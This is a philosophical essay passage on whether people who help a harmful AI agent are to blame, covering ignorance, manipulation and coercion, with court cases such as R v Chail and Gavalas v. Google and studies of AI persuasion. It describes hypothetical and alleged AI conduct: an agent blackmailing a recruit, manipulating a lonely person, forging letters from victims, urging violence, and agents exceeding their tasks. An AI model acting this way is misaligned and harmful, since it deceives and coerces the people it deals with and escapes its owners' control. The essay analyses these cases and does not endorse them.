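Most of the critics reject the claim that blame has to start with a knowing fault. William FitzPatrick (2008) argues that people can be to blame for ignorance that comes from laziness, overconfidence or a lack of curiosity, if they could reasonably have been expected to do better. George Sher, in *Who Knew?* (2009), describes a mother who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. She gets caught up in a problem there and forgets the dog. She never does anything she knows to be wrong, yet most people think she is to blame. Sher argues that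 she is to blame because she had the information she needed, fell below a reasonable standard by not using it, and did so because of her own attitudes and traits.

In Nomy Arpaly's view (2003), we blame people for caring too little about what matters morally, and what a person fails to notice can show how little they care. This gives a different result in Sher's case, since a mother who loves the dog and has one distracted afternoon does not seem indifferent to it. Similarly, Sher could still blame a contractor who missed obvious signs while nursing a sick child, but Arpaly probably would not.

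Neil Levy (2009) defends the stricter view against FitzPatrick. He argues that it is unreasonable to expect people to check when they see no reason to, because people can act only on the reasons they are aware of. On his view, it is unreasonable to expect them to have been more curious for the same reason.

Levy is right that this limits blame, and it is a good reason to blame a careless person less than one who knew. But it does not seem to remove blame altogether. On the strict view, the less a person thinks about others, the safer they are from blame, because someone who never wonders whom their work might hurt never knowingly decides not to find out. An AI looking for helpers would do well to recruit such people, and it would be odd if they were the least blameworthy. One can often test for indifference by asking whether the person would have noticed the same signs if their own money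 had been at stake. If so, they were able to notice but lacked concern for the other people involved.

### The contractor in month 1

We have assumed so far that the contractor had no reason to suspect fraud. Whether that is plausible depends on the details of the job, which three questions help identify.

*What warning signs were there?* Suppose the agent shows the contractor a certificate for a registered company, wants the accounts in the company's name and pays an ordinary hourly rate. The contractor has no reason to be suspicious. They would have a reason if the agent wanted the accounts in the contractor's own name and paid $150 for each one in cryptocurrency. Mehta and Deshkumar found a listing much like this, which they describe as typical of how criminals recruit people to move stolen money, and 35 people applied for it. They also wrote seven simple rules for spotting abusive listings,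 based on signs such as requests to create accounts, shared passwords, demands for confidentiality, and contact or payment outside the site. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and the researchers judged all but one of these to be abusive. The rules would do worse on new listings, because the researchers wrote them after studying this set. Still, an ordinary worker could recognise many of the signs.

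How much checking is reasonable depends on how much damage the job could do if the employer were dishonest. Looking up a company in Britain's public register is free and takes a few minutes. Asking for the owner's name and phoning them might take an hour. That is little to ask when strangers could lose their savings, but it would be absurd to demand it of the person walking in circles in Porto.

A check would often have revealed nothing wrong. The agent in Krook's scenario has a real company, so a search of the register would have found it. A contractor who skipped that search was careless, but a careful one would have learned nothing of the plan and opened the same accounts. It would be unfair to blame the contractor's carelessness for the victims' losses, though we can still criticise it.

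This defence doesn't help someone who already had strong suspicions, because they could have turned the job down without proof of a fraud. So the more obvious the warning signs, the less it matters whether a check would have worked.

If the company was registered and the pay was ordinary, the contractor is innocent on every view. In the case of the $150 accounts, blame depends on what the contractor was thinking. If they suspected a fraud and chose not to ask, the law would treat them much as if they had known. If they were thinking only about the money and suspected nothing, Zimmerman and Rosen would excuse them unless there was an earlier knowing fault, while FitzPatrick and Sher would not. FitzPatrick and Sher have the better case here, because the contractor would surely have asked more questions before putting their own savings into such an account. The contractor is then somewhat to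 blame in month 1, though much less than in month 4.

Starting out blameless doesn't excuse a helper indefinitely. If a bank writes to ask where the money is coming from, the contractor has a new sign to consider and has to answer the same three questions again.

### Whether an AI employer raises the duty to ask

Krook thinks courts may come to expect people to take reasonable care when they work for AI agents, and that this duty will grow as the public learns more about the risks. In his example, a worker whom an AI asks to accept a huge transfer of money would be negligent to accept it without checking.

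There are good reasons for such a duty. An AI agent may give an instruction that no human has read or had the chance to object to, whereas a person who passes on an instruction has at least seen it. Agents have also gone beyond their tasks in ways their owners did not want, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises the AI as a person, so unless somebody is legally responsible for it, the worker has an employer that nobody can sue.

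Most of what AI agents do is ordinary work, and a worker who treated every agent as a likely criminal would turn down many honest jobs. Human employers post fraudulent listings too. Workers on RentAHuman often can't tell whether their employer is a human or an AI agent, because the site's labels are unreliable. The site's customers know far more about the workers than the workers know about them. YeckehZaare found that 31 per cent of listings asked the worker for proof of identity, while the public data gave no way to verify whether a human or an agent had posted them. It would be unfair to hold workers to a duty that depends on a fact the site does not let them discover.

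The most reasonable position is that knowing one's employer is an AI removes a source of reassurance but is not in itself a warning sign. The lost reassurance doesn't matter if the job is harmless, such as holding up a sign. But before starting a job that involves bank accounts, passwords, identity documents or other people's money, the worker should find out which human or company is responsible for the AI.

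Workers should not rely on the agent's own answer, because a harmful agent could invent an owner as easily as the agent in the AISI incident invented several people to support its story. A useful check has to go through something the agent does not control, such as a phone number from an official register or a conversation with the bank. If the worker can't find anyone who will take responsibility for the agent, that is a warning sign, and for a job like the contractor's it is a good enough reason to refuse. Asking all the right questions may still not protect a person whose beliefs an agent has worked on over weeks or months.

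## Helpers whom the AI persuaded or deluded

Between month 4 and month 6, the contractor goes from working for the money to believing that AI should be in charge. Suppose the agent caused this change by talking with them every day. The contractor knows what the fraud is, so they can't plead ignorance, but they could claim that the agent put these convictions into their head. How far that excuses them depends on how the agent changed their beliefs.

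### Persuasion, manipulation and delusion

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). A persuader gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, while a manipulator avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. A manipulator can also avoid it by playing on someone's guilt or loneliness, or by waiting until they are exhausted. These methods can work just as well when the reasons for the conclusion are bad.

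A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it, usually because of mental illness. Since a delusion is a condition of the person rather than something another party does to them, an AI can strengthen one without manipulating anyone, for example by agreeing with whatever the user writes.

Rational persuasion does not reduce a helper's responsibility. If the agent persuades the contractor with honest arguments that AI should rule, the contractor is as responsible for acting on that belief as someone who found the same arguments in a book.

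Manipulation usually reduces a helper's responsibility, but it matters whether the manipulator changed the helper's beliefs or values. If the agent falsely convinces the contractor that a bank will refund every victim, an assessor can treat the contractor like any other deceived helper and ask whether they should have known better. The contractor is harder to judge if they know that the victims will lose their savings but have been manipulated into no longer caring.

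Delusion can remove responsibility altogether, though often it only reduces it. In *M'Naghten's Case* (1843), English judges proposed that people who are deluded about one subject but otherwise sane should be judged as if the imagined facts were real. Under this test, a man who kills someone because he wrongly believes that person is about to kill him should go free. If he kills in revenge for an imagined insult, he is guilty, because a real insult would not have justified killing either. The test is a useful starting point, but it assumes that an illness can damage one belief and leave the rest of a person's reasoning intact, which is often untrue.

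### The manipulation argument

Philosophers have invented many cases in which someone changes another person's values. In a mild one from Alfred Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and works very long hours. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests, so their dean hires brainwashers who secretly give Beth Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and is just as happy about it. Mele argues that Ann governs her own life and Beth does not, although their values are now alike.

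In another pair of Mele's cases, Chuck enjoys killing people, and he worked for years to rid himself of sympathy for them. Sally is exceptionally kind. One night brainwashers replace her values with Chuck's, and the next day she kills a neighbour without inner conflict. Most people would blame Chuck but not Sally. Mele concludes that blame depends on a person's history as well as their state of mind when they act. The brainwashers bypassed Sally's ability to control what she values, and she had no opportunity to get rid of the new values before she acted on them.

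Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to support a much broader conclusion. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), he describes four cases in which Professor Plum murders Ms White for his own advantage. He later revised some details, but the cases run roughly as follows.

1. Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he thinks about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, and he decides to kill White.
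2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and this leads him to the same decision.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing, but determinism is true, which means that the past and the laws of nature make everything that happens inevitable, including his decision.

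In all four versions, Plum wants to kill White and approves of that desire. The decision fits his character, and he can be moved by moral reasons on other occasions. Many philosophers think that people who meet conditions like these are responsible for what they do, even if determinism is true.

Pereboom argues that Plum is clearly not responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. It can hardly matter whether they do their work just before the murder or decades earlier, or whether parents do it instead, and it doesn't seem to matter whether anyone intended the result. So if Plum isn't responsible in the first case, he isn't responsible in the last. Pereboom thinks this is because factors beyond Plum's control determined what he did in every case. If determinism is true, the same is true of everybody, so nobody deserves blame.

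Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) contains a shorter argument to the same effect. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, knows its whole state and all its laws. She assembles a fertilised egg that she knows will grow into a man, Ernie, who thirty years later will do a particular thing after careful thought. She never interferes with him again. If Ernie isn't responsible for that act, it is hard to see why someone born in the usual way into the same universe would be. Mele doesn't commit himself to the argument's conclusion.

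These arguments apply to everyone, so they give the contractor no special excuse. If Pereboom is right, the contractor doesn't deserve blame for what they did in month 6, but they didn't deserve it in month 4 either, and neither does a gangster who runs a fraud without any AI. Pereboom thinks society may still restrain dangerous people and try to reform them, but he denies that they deserve to suffer for what they did.

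### Whether the person can still respond to reasons

The main reply is that responsibility depends on whether a person can respond to reasons, and that determinism does not remove this ability. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the best-known version in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). An ordinary thief would leave a purse alone if he learned that it belonged to a friend, whereas someone with an overpowering compulsion to steal would take it anyway. The ordinary thief is responsible because the process that led to the theft could have responded to a good enough reason to stop.

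Fischer and Ravizza set two requirements for this ability. The person must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense to an outsider. There must also be at least some circumstances in which they would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. This is deliberately easy to meet, since a weak-willed person who sees good reasons and usually ignores them can still be to blame.

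But Pereboom designed Plum to meet conditions of this kind, and the brainwashed Sally might meet them too. Fischer and Ravizza therefore add that the process must be the person's own. People normally make it their own while growing up, as they come to see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the results. Sally did this for her old way of thinking but not for the one she woke up with.

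Michael McKenna (2008) gives a tougher reply, which takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order. He points out that even if determinism is true, it is far from obvious that the ordinary Plum is blameless. If nothing important changes between the cases, it can't be obvious that the Plum with the remote-controlled brain is blameless either. This is a fair answer, but it requires us to doubt that this second Plum is blameless, which most people find very hard to do.

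An assessor doesn't need to settle the dispute about determinism, because the answer would apply equally to manipulated helpers and ordinary ones and so can't distinguish them. The useful differences are whether the person could still respond to reasons and whether their new values came through their own judgement or bypassed it.

### Values that an AI changed gradually

The agent has to influence the contractor through messages, which the contractor reads, thinks about and answers. They could object or stop reading at any point, so their own judgement is involved at every step. That makes them more responsible than Sally, whose values were rewritten overnight.

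However, gradual change is also hard to notice, because the contractor judges each new claim by values that the agent has already shifted a little. A suggestion that would have appalled the contractor in the first week may seem like a small step by the sixth.

If the agent sends the contractor essays in favour of rule by AI, along with the best replies from critics, and wins the contractor over after two months of argument, the contractor is fully responsible for recruiting others. The agent might instead discover that the contractor is lonely after a divorce and keep them company late into the night. When the contractor's sister asks awkward questions, it might suggest that she is jealous. It might also invent letters from victims who don't mind having lost their money. The contractor would end up with the same beliefs but be less to blame, because the agent would have instilled them mostly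 by bypassing the contractor's judgement.

A helper whom the AI persuaded or deluded may still be partly to blame. Suppose a real victim writes to the contractor that she has lost the deposit for her house. If the contractor is shaken by the letter but carries on, they have understood a strong reason to stop and acted against it. If the AI agent intercepts the letter, the contractor never had that reason. If the contractor reads it and feels nothing, an assessor could ask whether they would have stopped for their own sister. Someone who would have can still understand what it means to rob a person, but has failed to apply that understanding to strangers.

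The contractor's plea has a further weakness. By the time these conversations began, they knew that the agent was a fraudster and had blackmailed them. Someone who continues to take moral advice from a known crook bears some responsibility for where it leads. This is the same reasoning that makes people answerable for ignorance when they are to blame for an earlier failure to check. It would not apply to a person who trusted an ordinary chatbot with no reason to suspect it. (Whether convictions with this history count as the contractor's own endorsement of the agent's aim is a separate matter.)

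### How strongly AI can influence people

The plea "the AI talked me into it" is more believable if AI systems are good at persuading people. The best evidence that they are is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of these, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Of those who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after a conversation with an AI.

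In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave about 21p more than those who had chatted about something unrelated. Professional fundraisers, from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years, increased donations by about 7p.

The AI seems to have won by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive.

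This makes persuasion and manipulation harder to separate. The AI was giving people reasons, but few people could check 37 claims in the 14 minutes of a typical conversation. Someone who changes their mind under those conditions has not really had a chance to inspect and reject the reasons, as Simon's definition requires. But nobody has to act on a conversation right away, and the contractor had weeks to look things up.

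The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's average effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they detected no effect on a new decision about donating. The AI's influence is therefore a weaker explanation for a helper who keeps recruiting long after losing touch with it. An agent that talks to someone every day might renew the effect before it fades, but these experiments did not test that.

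Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested influence over a longer period. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A second group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinions by 21 points. A comparison group used only the unmodified chatbot.

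This is good evidence against the idea that a chatbot can quietly change anyone's convictions. It is weaker evidence about the contractor, because the chatbot could discuss the policy only when users brought it up. An agent trying to recruit someone can bring up its own subject every day, and it can exploit the person's loneliness as well as try to change their opinions.

Manipulation looks stronger in a smaller experiment, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its 233 participants considered imaginary problems about money or relationships, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options before and after talking to an AI. Some AIs had secret instructions to push a harmful option, and others tried to help.

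In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 42 per cent of cases after talking to a manipulative AI, compared with 13 per cent after talking to a helpful one. In the financial problems, they switched in about 60 per cent of cases after talking to a manipulative AI. For the helpful AI, the paper gives 35.8 per cent in one place and 28.3 per cent in another. Teaching the AI established psychological tactics made little difference to how often people switched. Most participants who talked to a manipulative AI still described it as helpful.

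If more than half of ordinary people make a bad choice after such a conversation, it would be unfair to treat a helper who makes a similar mistake as unusually foolish. But the participants in this experiment lost nothing by their choices, and the harmful options would mostly have hurt the participants themselves. People may resist more when they have to hurt someone else.

An AI's influence on people's opinions is also a poor guide to its influence on their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. In another experiment, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Discussing the decision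 with ChatGPT-5.5 or with another person did not change how much they gave. They may have been harder to persuade because more money was at stake, or because an adviser has less reason to push than a fundraiser.

AI can also make wrongdoing easier without persuading anyone. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so that people could earn more by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. Honesty fell to about 75 per cent when they had to give a machine an exact rule for what to report, to about 50 per cent when they trained the machine by choosing example data, and to about 15 per cent when they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit.

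The participants used the machine to cheat without being led into it, and they knew what turning the dial towards profit would do, so they are fully responsible. The finding is relevant to the contractor in month 6, who now helps to shape the plan. A contractor who tells the agent to "grow the network" and doesn't ask how is in much the same position as someone who turned the dial, and can't blame the agent's influence for that choice.

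None of these researchers tried to lead people into serious harm, and doing so would have been unethical. Giving 21p to charity or lying about a die is very different from robbing strangers for months. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that the strong effects seen in studies have not appeared in the wider world. That should make an assessor sceptical of a healthy adult who claims that an AI overpowered their judgement. Still, an average can hide a few people whom the AI influenced very strongly, and an AI that talks to millions would need only a few. The evidence largely leaves out those most at risk. Sabour and colleagues, for instance, screened out people whose health made them vulnerable to distress. Two court cases concern vulnerable people.

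### R v Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill Queen Elizabeth II. For the previous three weeks he had been talking to Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika. They exchanged more than 5,000 messages, according to a BBC report by Singleton, Gerken and McMahon (2023). He pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act.

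Mr Justice Hilliard described the conversations in his *Sentencing Remarks* (2023). Chail told the chatbot that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. When he asked if he was mad or delusional, it replied that it didn't think so. Three days before the arrest he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. But it had also told him that his purpose was to live.

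The psychiatrists disagreed about how ill Chail had been, but two of them thought the chatbot might have influenced him. Dr Brown, who was treating him, believed that his loneliness, depression and suicidal state had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Professor Blackwood, whom the prosecution had instructed, did not think Chail was psychotic but accepted that the chatbot's supportive replies might have strengthened his intentions.

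Hilliard found that Chail had become psychotic by the time of the offences and was deluded in believing that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot. But he held that Chail's responsibility was "still significant". Chail had thought of killing the Queen early in 2021, before he was ill, and had applied for military and police jobs partly to get closer to her. He bought the crossbow in November, before joining Replika in December. Hilliard reduced each sentence by about a sixth for mental disorder but made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement. The sentences totalled nine years, and Chail was to stay in a secure hospital until he was well enough for prison.

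Chail's plan was his own and the chatbot at most encouraged it, so he was not really a helper. His case still shows how a court treats encouragement by an AI when the person already had the aim. Hilliard treated the chatbot mainly as evidence of Chail's state of mind, which seems right because the plan was months older than the conversations.

The M'Naghten test leads to the same conclusion. Chail said he wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, which took place before the Queen was born. Even if an angel really had been speaking to him, killing her would have been murder. He also gave himself up, and later told police that he had remembered the chatbot's message that his purpose was to live. The judge accepted this account. It suggests that Chail could still respond to a reason not to kill, although that reason came from a being that did not exist.

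One can still question how much weight the earlier plan should carry. Many people have violent fantasies and never act on them, and his illness may have removed whatever was holding him back. Hilliard answered that the illness developed gradually and that Chail sometimes had insight into it. That is a good reason not to excuse him completely, but a reduction of a sixth looks small for someone who, as the judge accepted, had lost touch with reality.

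### Gavalas v. Google

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025. His father, Joel Gavalas, blames Google's chatbot Gemini for the death and sued Google and its parent company Alphabet in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026. No court has ruled on whether his account is true.

In CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man*, lawyers for Jonathan Gavalas's father say that Jonathan began using Gemini in August 2025 for writing, shopping and travel plans. Within days the conversations resembled a romance. The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini* reports further allegations that Gemini claimed to be a conscious superintelligence, called Jonathan its husband, and told him he had been chosen to free it from captivity. It then allegedly sent him on "missions". On one, he drove for more than 90 minutes, armed,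 to a site near Miami airport to intercept a truck supposedly carrying a humanoid robot. Gemini had allegedly told him to stage an accident that would destroy the truck and any witnesses, but no truck came. The father alleges that the chatbot later encouraged his son to kill himself so that the two could be together.

Google offered its condolences and said that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm, but acknowledged that its models are imperfect. It also said that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. On 15 May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a suitable basis for a product liability claim, according to Mealey's report *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The motion appears to be the latest publicly reported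 step in the case.

Chail had a plan before he used the chatbot, but if the father's account is accurate, Jonathan Gavalas seems to have had none, and the missions came from Gemini. That makes him much more like Sally. If a truck had arrived and its driver had died, the driver's family would have had good reason to be angry, but much less reason to blame Gavalas than if he had thought of the attack himself.

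Under the M'Naghten test, some force might have been defensible if federal agents really had been holding a conscious being captive, but killing witnesses would not have been. However, the test works only if a person can still reason normally about everything outside the delusion, and the father describes a man who could not.

How Gemini responded to Jonathan's doubts also matters. His father alleges that Jonathan once asked whether the whole thing was a role-playing game, and that Gemini dismissed the question. If so, Jonathan tried to check his beliefs, and the chatbot undermined what remained of his ability to respond to reasons. Google's statement suggests that he also repeatedly received true information. Both accounts could be correct. Chail's chatbot told him that it was a robot "through and through", and the next day it told him that their love was real. Hilliard accepted that Chail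 had sometimes tested his beliefs against reality but had not accepted the results. A correct statement from a chatbot may do little for someone who is ill, especially if the same chatbot soon contradicts it.

These allegations could all be true even if Gemini had no aim of its own. The father's lawyers argue that Google designed it never to break character and to keep users emotionally dependent, so on their theory the missions came from a story that the system kept extending. If they are right, Jonathan was the victim of a badly designed product and a helper only in the loosest sense. But an AI with a harmful aim could recruit people in the same way, and they would have the same claim to be excused.

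Fear may also have played a part. Gemini allegedly told Jonathan that government agents were watching him and, when he sent it a photo of a car's number plate, replied that they had followed him home. This was a false warning about other people, whereas the contractor in month 2 faced a threat from the agent itself.

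## Whether the pressure was coercion

In month 2 the agent tells the contractor to keep opening accounts or it will publish their private messages. Most people would call this coercion. They would be less sure if the agent had said it would stop paying or switch off software the contractor relies on, or had said only that people who leave such schemes tend to get caught. All of these put pressure on the contractor, and philosophers have argued since the late 1960s about which kinds of pressure count as coercion.

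Coercion can work through physical force or threats. Maximilian Kiener points out in *Coercion* that force acts on a person's body, whereas a threat works only if the person then does something. A software agent will mostly have to rely on threats. Its victims therefore still act, so an assessor can still judge what they did.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Robert Nozick set the terms of the debate in a 1969 article. Roughly, for the pressure to count as coercion under his conditions, the agent must try to keep the contractor from quitting by telling them it will do something, if they quit, that makes quitting less attractive than staying. The contractor must believe this and stay partly to avoid what the agent said it would do.

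These conditions don't yet separate a threat from an offer. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept, but the same words can make either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out, "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company that sells a life-saving drug. One can tell which it is by comparing the outcome the person likes less with the baseline. A robber's victim would normally keep both their money and their life, so being shot is worse than the baseline, and the robber has made a threat. A travel agent's customer who doesn't pay gets no holiday, but people normally don't get holidays they haven't paid for, so the agent has made an offer.

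Nozick saw that "normally" can mean either what usually happens (the statistical baseline) or what morality requires (the moral baseline). In his example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day the owner promises to skip the next beating if the slave carries out a certain task. This is an offer relative to the statistical baseline, because the slave can avoid an otherwise certain beating, but a threat relative to the moral baseline, because nobody should be beating the slave at all. Nozick resolves the conflict by using the baseline that the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the owner has made a threat.

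This gives the right answer about the slave, but it is hard to see why the recipient's preferences should settle the matter only when the two baselines disagree. Michael Gorr proposed that they should always settle it. But his view implies that an electricity company threatens its customers whenever it says it will cut off people who don't pay, because customers would prefer free electricity.

### Wertheimer's two tests

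Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) relies on the moral baseline and sets two tests for coercion. The proposal must be wrongful, which usually means the coercer proposes to violate the other person's rights. The person must also be entitled to give in. Kiener illustrates the entitlement test with someone who threatens to trample your flowers unless you kill a stranger. The threat is wrongful, but you may not kill to save your flowers. If someone threatens to cut off your arm unless you damage a car, you may damage the car.

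In *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, Michael Garnett (2018) gives two cases that support the wrongfulness test. A private pharmacist sells a man the medicine he urgently needs for a fair price of $50. A public pharmacist, whose job is to hand out the same medicine free, refuses to give it to another man without a $50 bribe. Each man must pay $50 or go without, yet only the man who paid the bribe can complain of coercion and ask for his money back. This seems to be because he had a right to the medicine.

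The usual objection to the wrongfulness test is that police officers and robbers can use the same method. An officer who tells a gunman to drop the weapon or be shot is acting rightly, but it sounds odd to deny that the officer is coercing the gunman. The entitlement test has a different weakness. If we have to know whether the contractor was entitled to give in before we can tell whether they were coerced, the coercion can't explain why giving in was acceptable.

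Some theorists respond that "coercion" means different things for different purposes. A threat to break someone's window unless they kill a neighbour wrongs the person threatened, but it does not lessen their blame for the killing. This is the most useful way to read Wertheimer. The wrongfulness test is about what the AI did to the helper, and the entitlement test is about what the helper may do to others. An assessor who has established that the agent coerced the contractor therefore still has to decide whether the coercion removes the contractor's blame.

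### Pressure and power

Joel Feinberg's account of coercion does not use a baseline. On his view, coercion depends on how much a person dreads the alternative and how much pressure they feel, so some offers can be coercive. In his example, a woman cannot afford the treatment that would save her child's life, and a millionaire offers to pay for it if she has sex with him. The millionaire did not make the child ill and has no control over her situation, but she has no acceptable way to refuse.

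Critics object that Feinberg must then count any sufficiently tempting offer as coercive. He must also say that the threat of a pat on the back coerces someone who is terrified of being patted. The second result seems less strange when the threat comes from an AI that has read years of a person's messages. Such an AI could discover a private fear and base its threat on it, and it would be unfair to dismiss the victim's fear because most people don't share it.

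Scott Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and the Importance of the Coercer*, objects that theories of this kind focus almost entirely on the victim. They treat the coercer much like a natural disaster, which matters only because it leaves the victim with a hard choice. He thinks coercion is a use of power over someone, and that its clearest basis is the ability to use force or violence against them with little fear of the same in return. Economic and social power can play a similar role. He can therefore say that the robber and the police officer both coerce people without deciding whether either is right to do so.

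Anderson's emphasis on power also explains why threats work, even though a coercer who carries one out after the victim has refused usually loses something and gains nothing. The coercer is often so much stronger that this loss would be very small, and the victim would be unwise to count on restraint. Without that difference in power, a rational victim should refuse, and a rational coercer should not bother to threaten. An AI agent could publish someone's secrets in seconds and would have much less to fear than a human blackmailer, who risks prison and revenge, so people may have more reason to believe the AI's threats.

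### Blackmail, pay and a service the helper needs

The month 2 threat easily passes the wrongfulness test. The contractor's messages would normally stay private, and the contractor has a right to keep them private, so publishing them would leave the contractor worse off on either baseline. The agent also has the messages and the means to publish them, which gives it the power Anderson requires.

The case is harder if the agent threatens to tell the police about the accounts the contractor opened. Anyone may report a crime, so the contractor has no right to the agent's silence. Some who use a moral baseline therefore add that a threat to do something legitimate becomes illegitimate when the coercer ties it to an improper demand. This seems right, since a neighbour may report a burglar but may not threaten to report him unless he robs another house.

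A threat can also be wrongful without forcing anyone to do anything. Garnett describes a customs official who threatens to confiscate a rich traveller's tie, which would cost $110 to replace. The traveller pays a $100 bribe to keep it. The official has wronged the traveller, but the traveller could easily have refused. The contractor is in much the same position if the messages contain only rude jokes about a former boss, but the pressure is far greater if a violent former partner would learn from them where the contractor lives.

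The agent might present a threat as a warning. Garnett says that if I tell you a bridge is unsafe and you take another road, I haven't subjected you to my will. I have if I damaged the bridge to make you change your route, or if the bridge is sound and I lied. "People who leave get caught" is a warning if it is true and the agent has no part in catching them. If the agent would tip off the police, it is a threat. If the agent made it up, Garnett would say that the agent had subjected the contractor to its will, although the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry distinguishes false warnings from coercion. Either way, the contractor could say that the agent had deceived them.

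By month 4 the contractor is staying for the pay. Suppose they have no other income and will lose their home without it. Nozick and Wertheimer would say the agent has made an offer, since the contractor would be no better off without it and has no right to the agent's money. Saying that the pay will stop when the work does does not turn the offer into a threat, because paid work normally operates that way and the contractor can hardly claim a right to earn money from fraud.

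Feinberg would probably call the offer coercive, because the alternative is homelessness. David Zimmerman would do so only if the agent were actively keeping the contractor from something better. In his example, an employer offers starvation wages to someone stranded on an island and prevents anyone from building a boat. An agent could do something similar by secretly writing to other clients to ruin the contractor's reputation. But in that case the sabotage seems coercive, rather than the offer of work.

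Garnett thinks both sides have a point. He imagines a man in extreme poverty who sells a kidney for $1,000 because he sees no other way to get money. If the question is whether the buyer violated the man's rights, the man was not coerced. But he had to serve the buyer's purposes to survive, which is bad for him even if nobody broke a rule. He would depend just as much on the buyer's will if the price were a million dollars, though it would then be harder to say the buyer had exploited him.

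Nozick's and Wertheimer's accounts are better than Feinberg's for judging a helper. Feinberg designed his mainly for people who agree to something harmful or dangerous to themselves. The mother's consent to the millionaire may well be worthless, but that doesn't mean she could rob a stranger for him and plead coercion. The same is true of the contractor. Their poverty may count in their favour as a hardship, but an offer to relieve it is not a threat.

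The loss of a service is harder to classify. Suppose a blind man uses an AI assistant to read his post and guide him around town. One morning the assistant says it will stop unless he opens a bank account for it. If he has paid for the year, he is like the man whom the public pharmacist asked for a bribe. If the service is free and may end at any time, losing it would leave him worse off than he had every reason to expect, but no worse off than he has a right to be, which is the reverse of the slave case. Nozick would use the baseline the man prefers, in which the service continues, and call the proposal a threat. Wertheimer would find it harder to call it a threat, unless he also counted it as wrongful to tie a legitimate withdrawal to a criminal demand.

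Joan McGregor's account is more helpful here because she considers bargaining power. On her view, a stronger party can coerce a weaker one if the weaker party has nowhere else to go and the stronger party controls whether something seriously bad happens to them, and takes advantage of this. Losing the assistant would only be a nuisance if the blind man could install another within the hour, but if it holds years of information about his home and medicines that no rival can import, it has that kind of power over him.

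Emotional dependence can have a similar effect. Garnett describes someone who gives up their religious community because the partner they love threatens to leave. Nobody has a right to another person's love, so Wertheimer would not call this coercion, but the person still acts out of fear and for someone else's purposes. A user in love with a companion chatbot could be just as vulnerable if it threatened to end the relationship.

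### Complying for another reason

A threat can be serious and wrongful without being the reason someone complied. Kiener's example is a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake but hands over the money out of pity. Most theorists would say the robber tried to coerce the victim and failed. Someone who pleads coercion is explaining why they acted, so a threat that didn't influence them can't support the plea.

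People often act for more than one reason. For Nozick, it is enough that avoiding the threatened harm was part of the person's reason. Garnett is stricter. He describes a victim who fears a highwayman but also pities him so much that they would have given him the money anyway, and says this victim has not acted under a foreign will. By the same reasoning, if the contractor had already decided to carry on for the money when the blackmail message arrived, the message did not coerce them, even if it frightened them.

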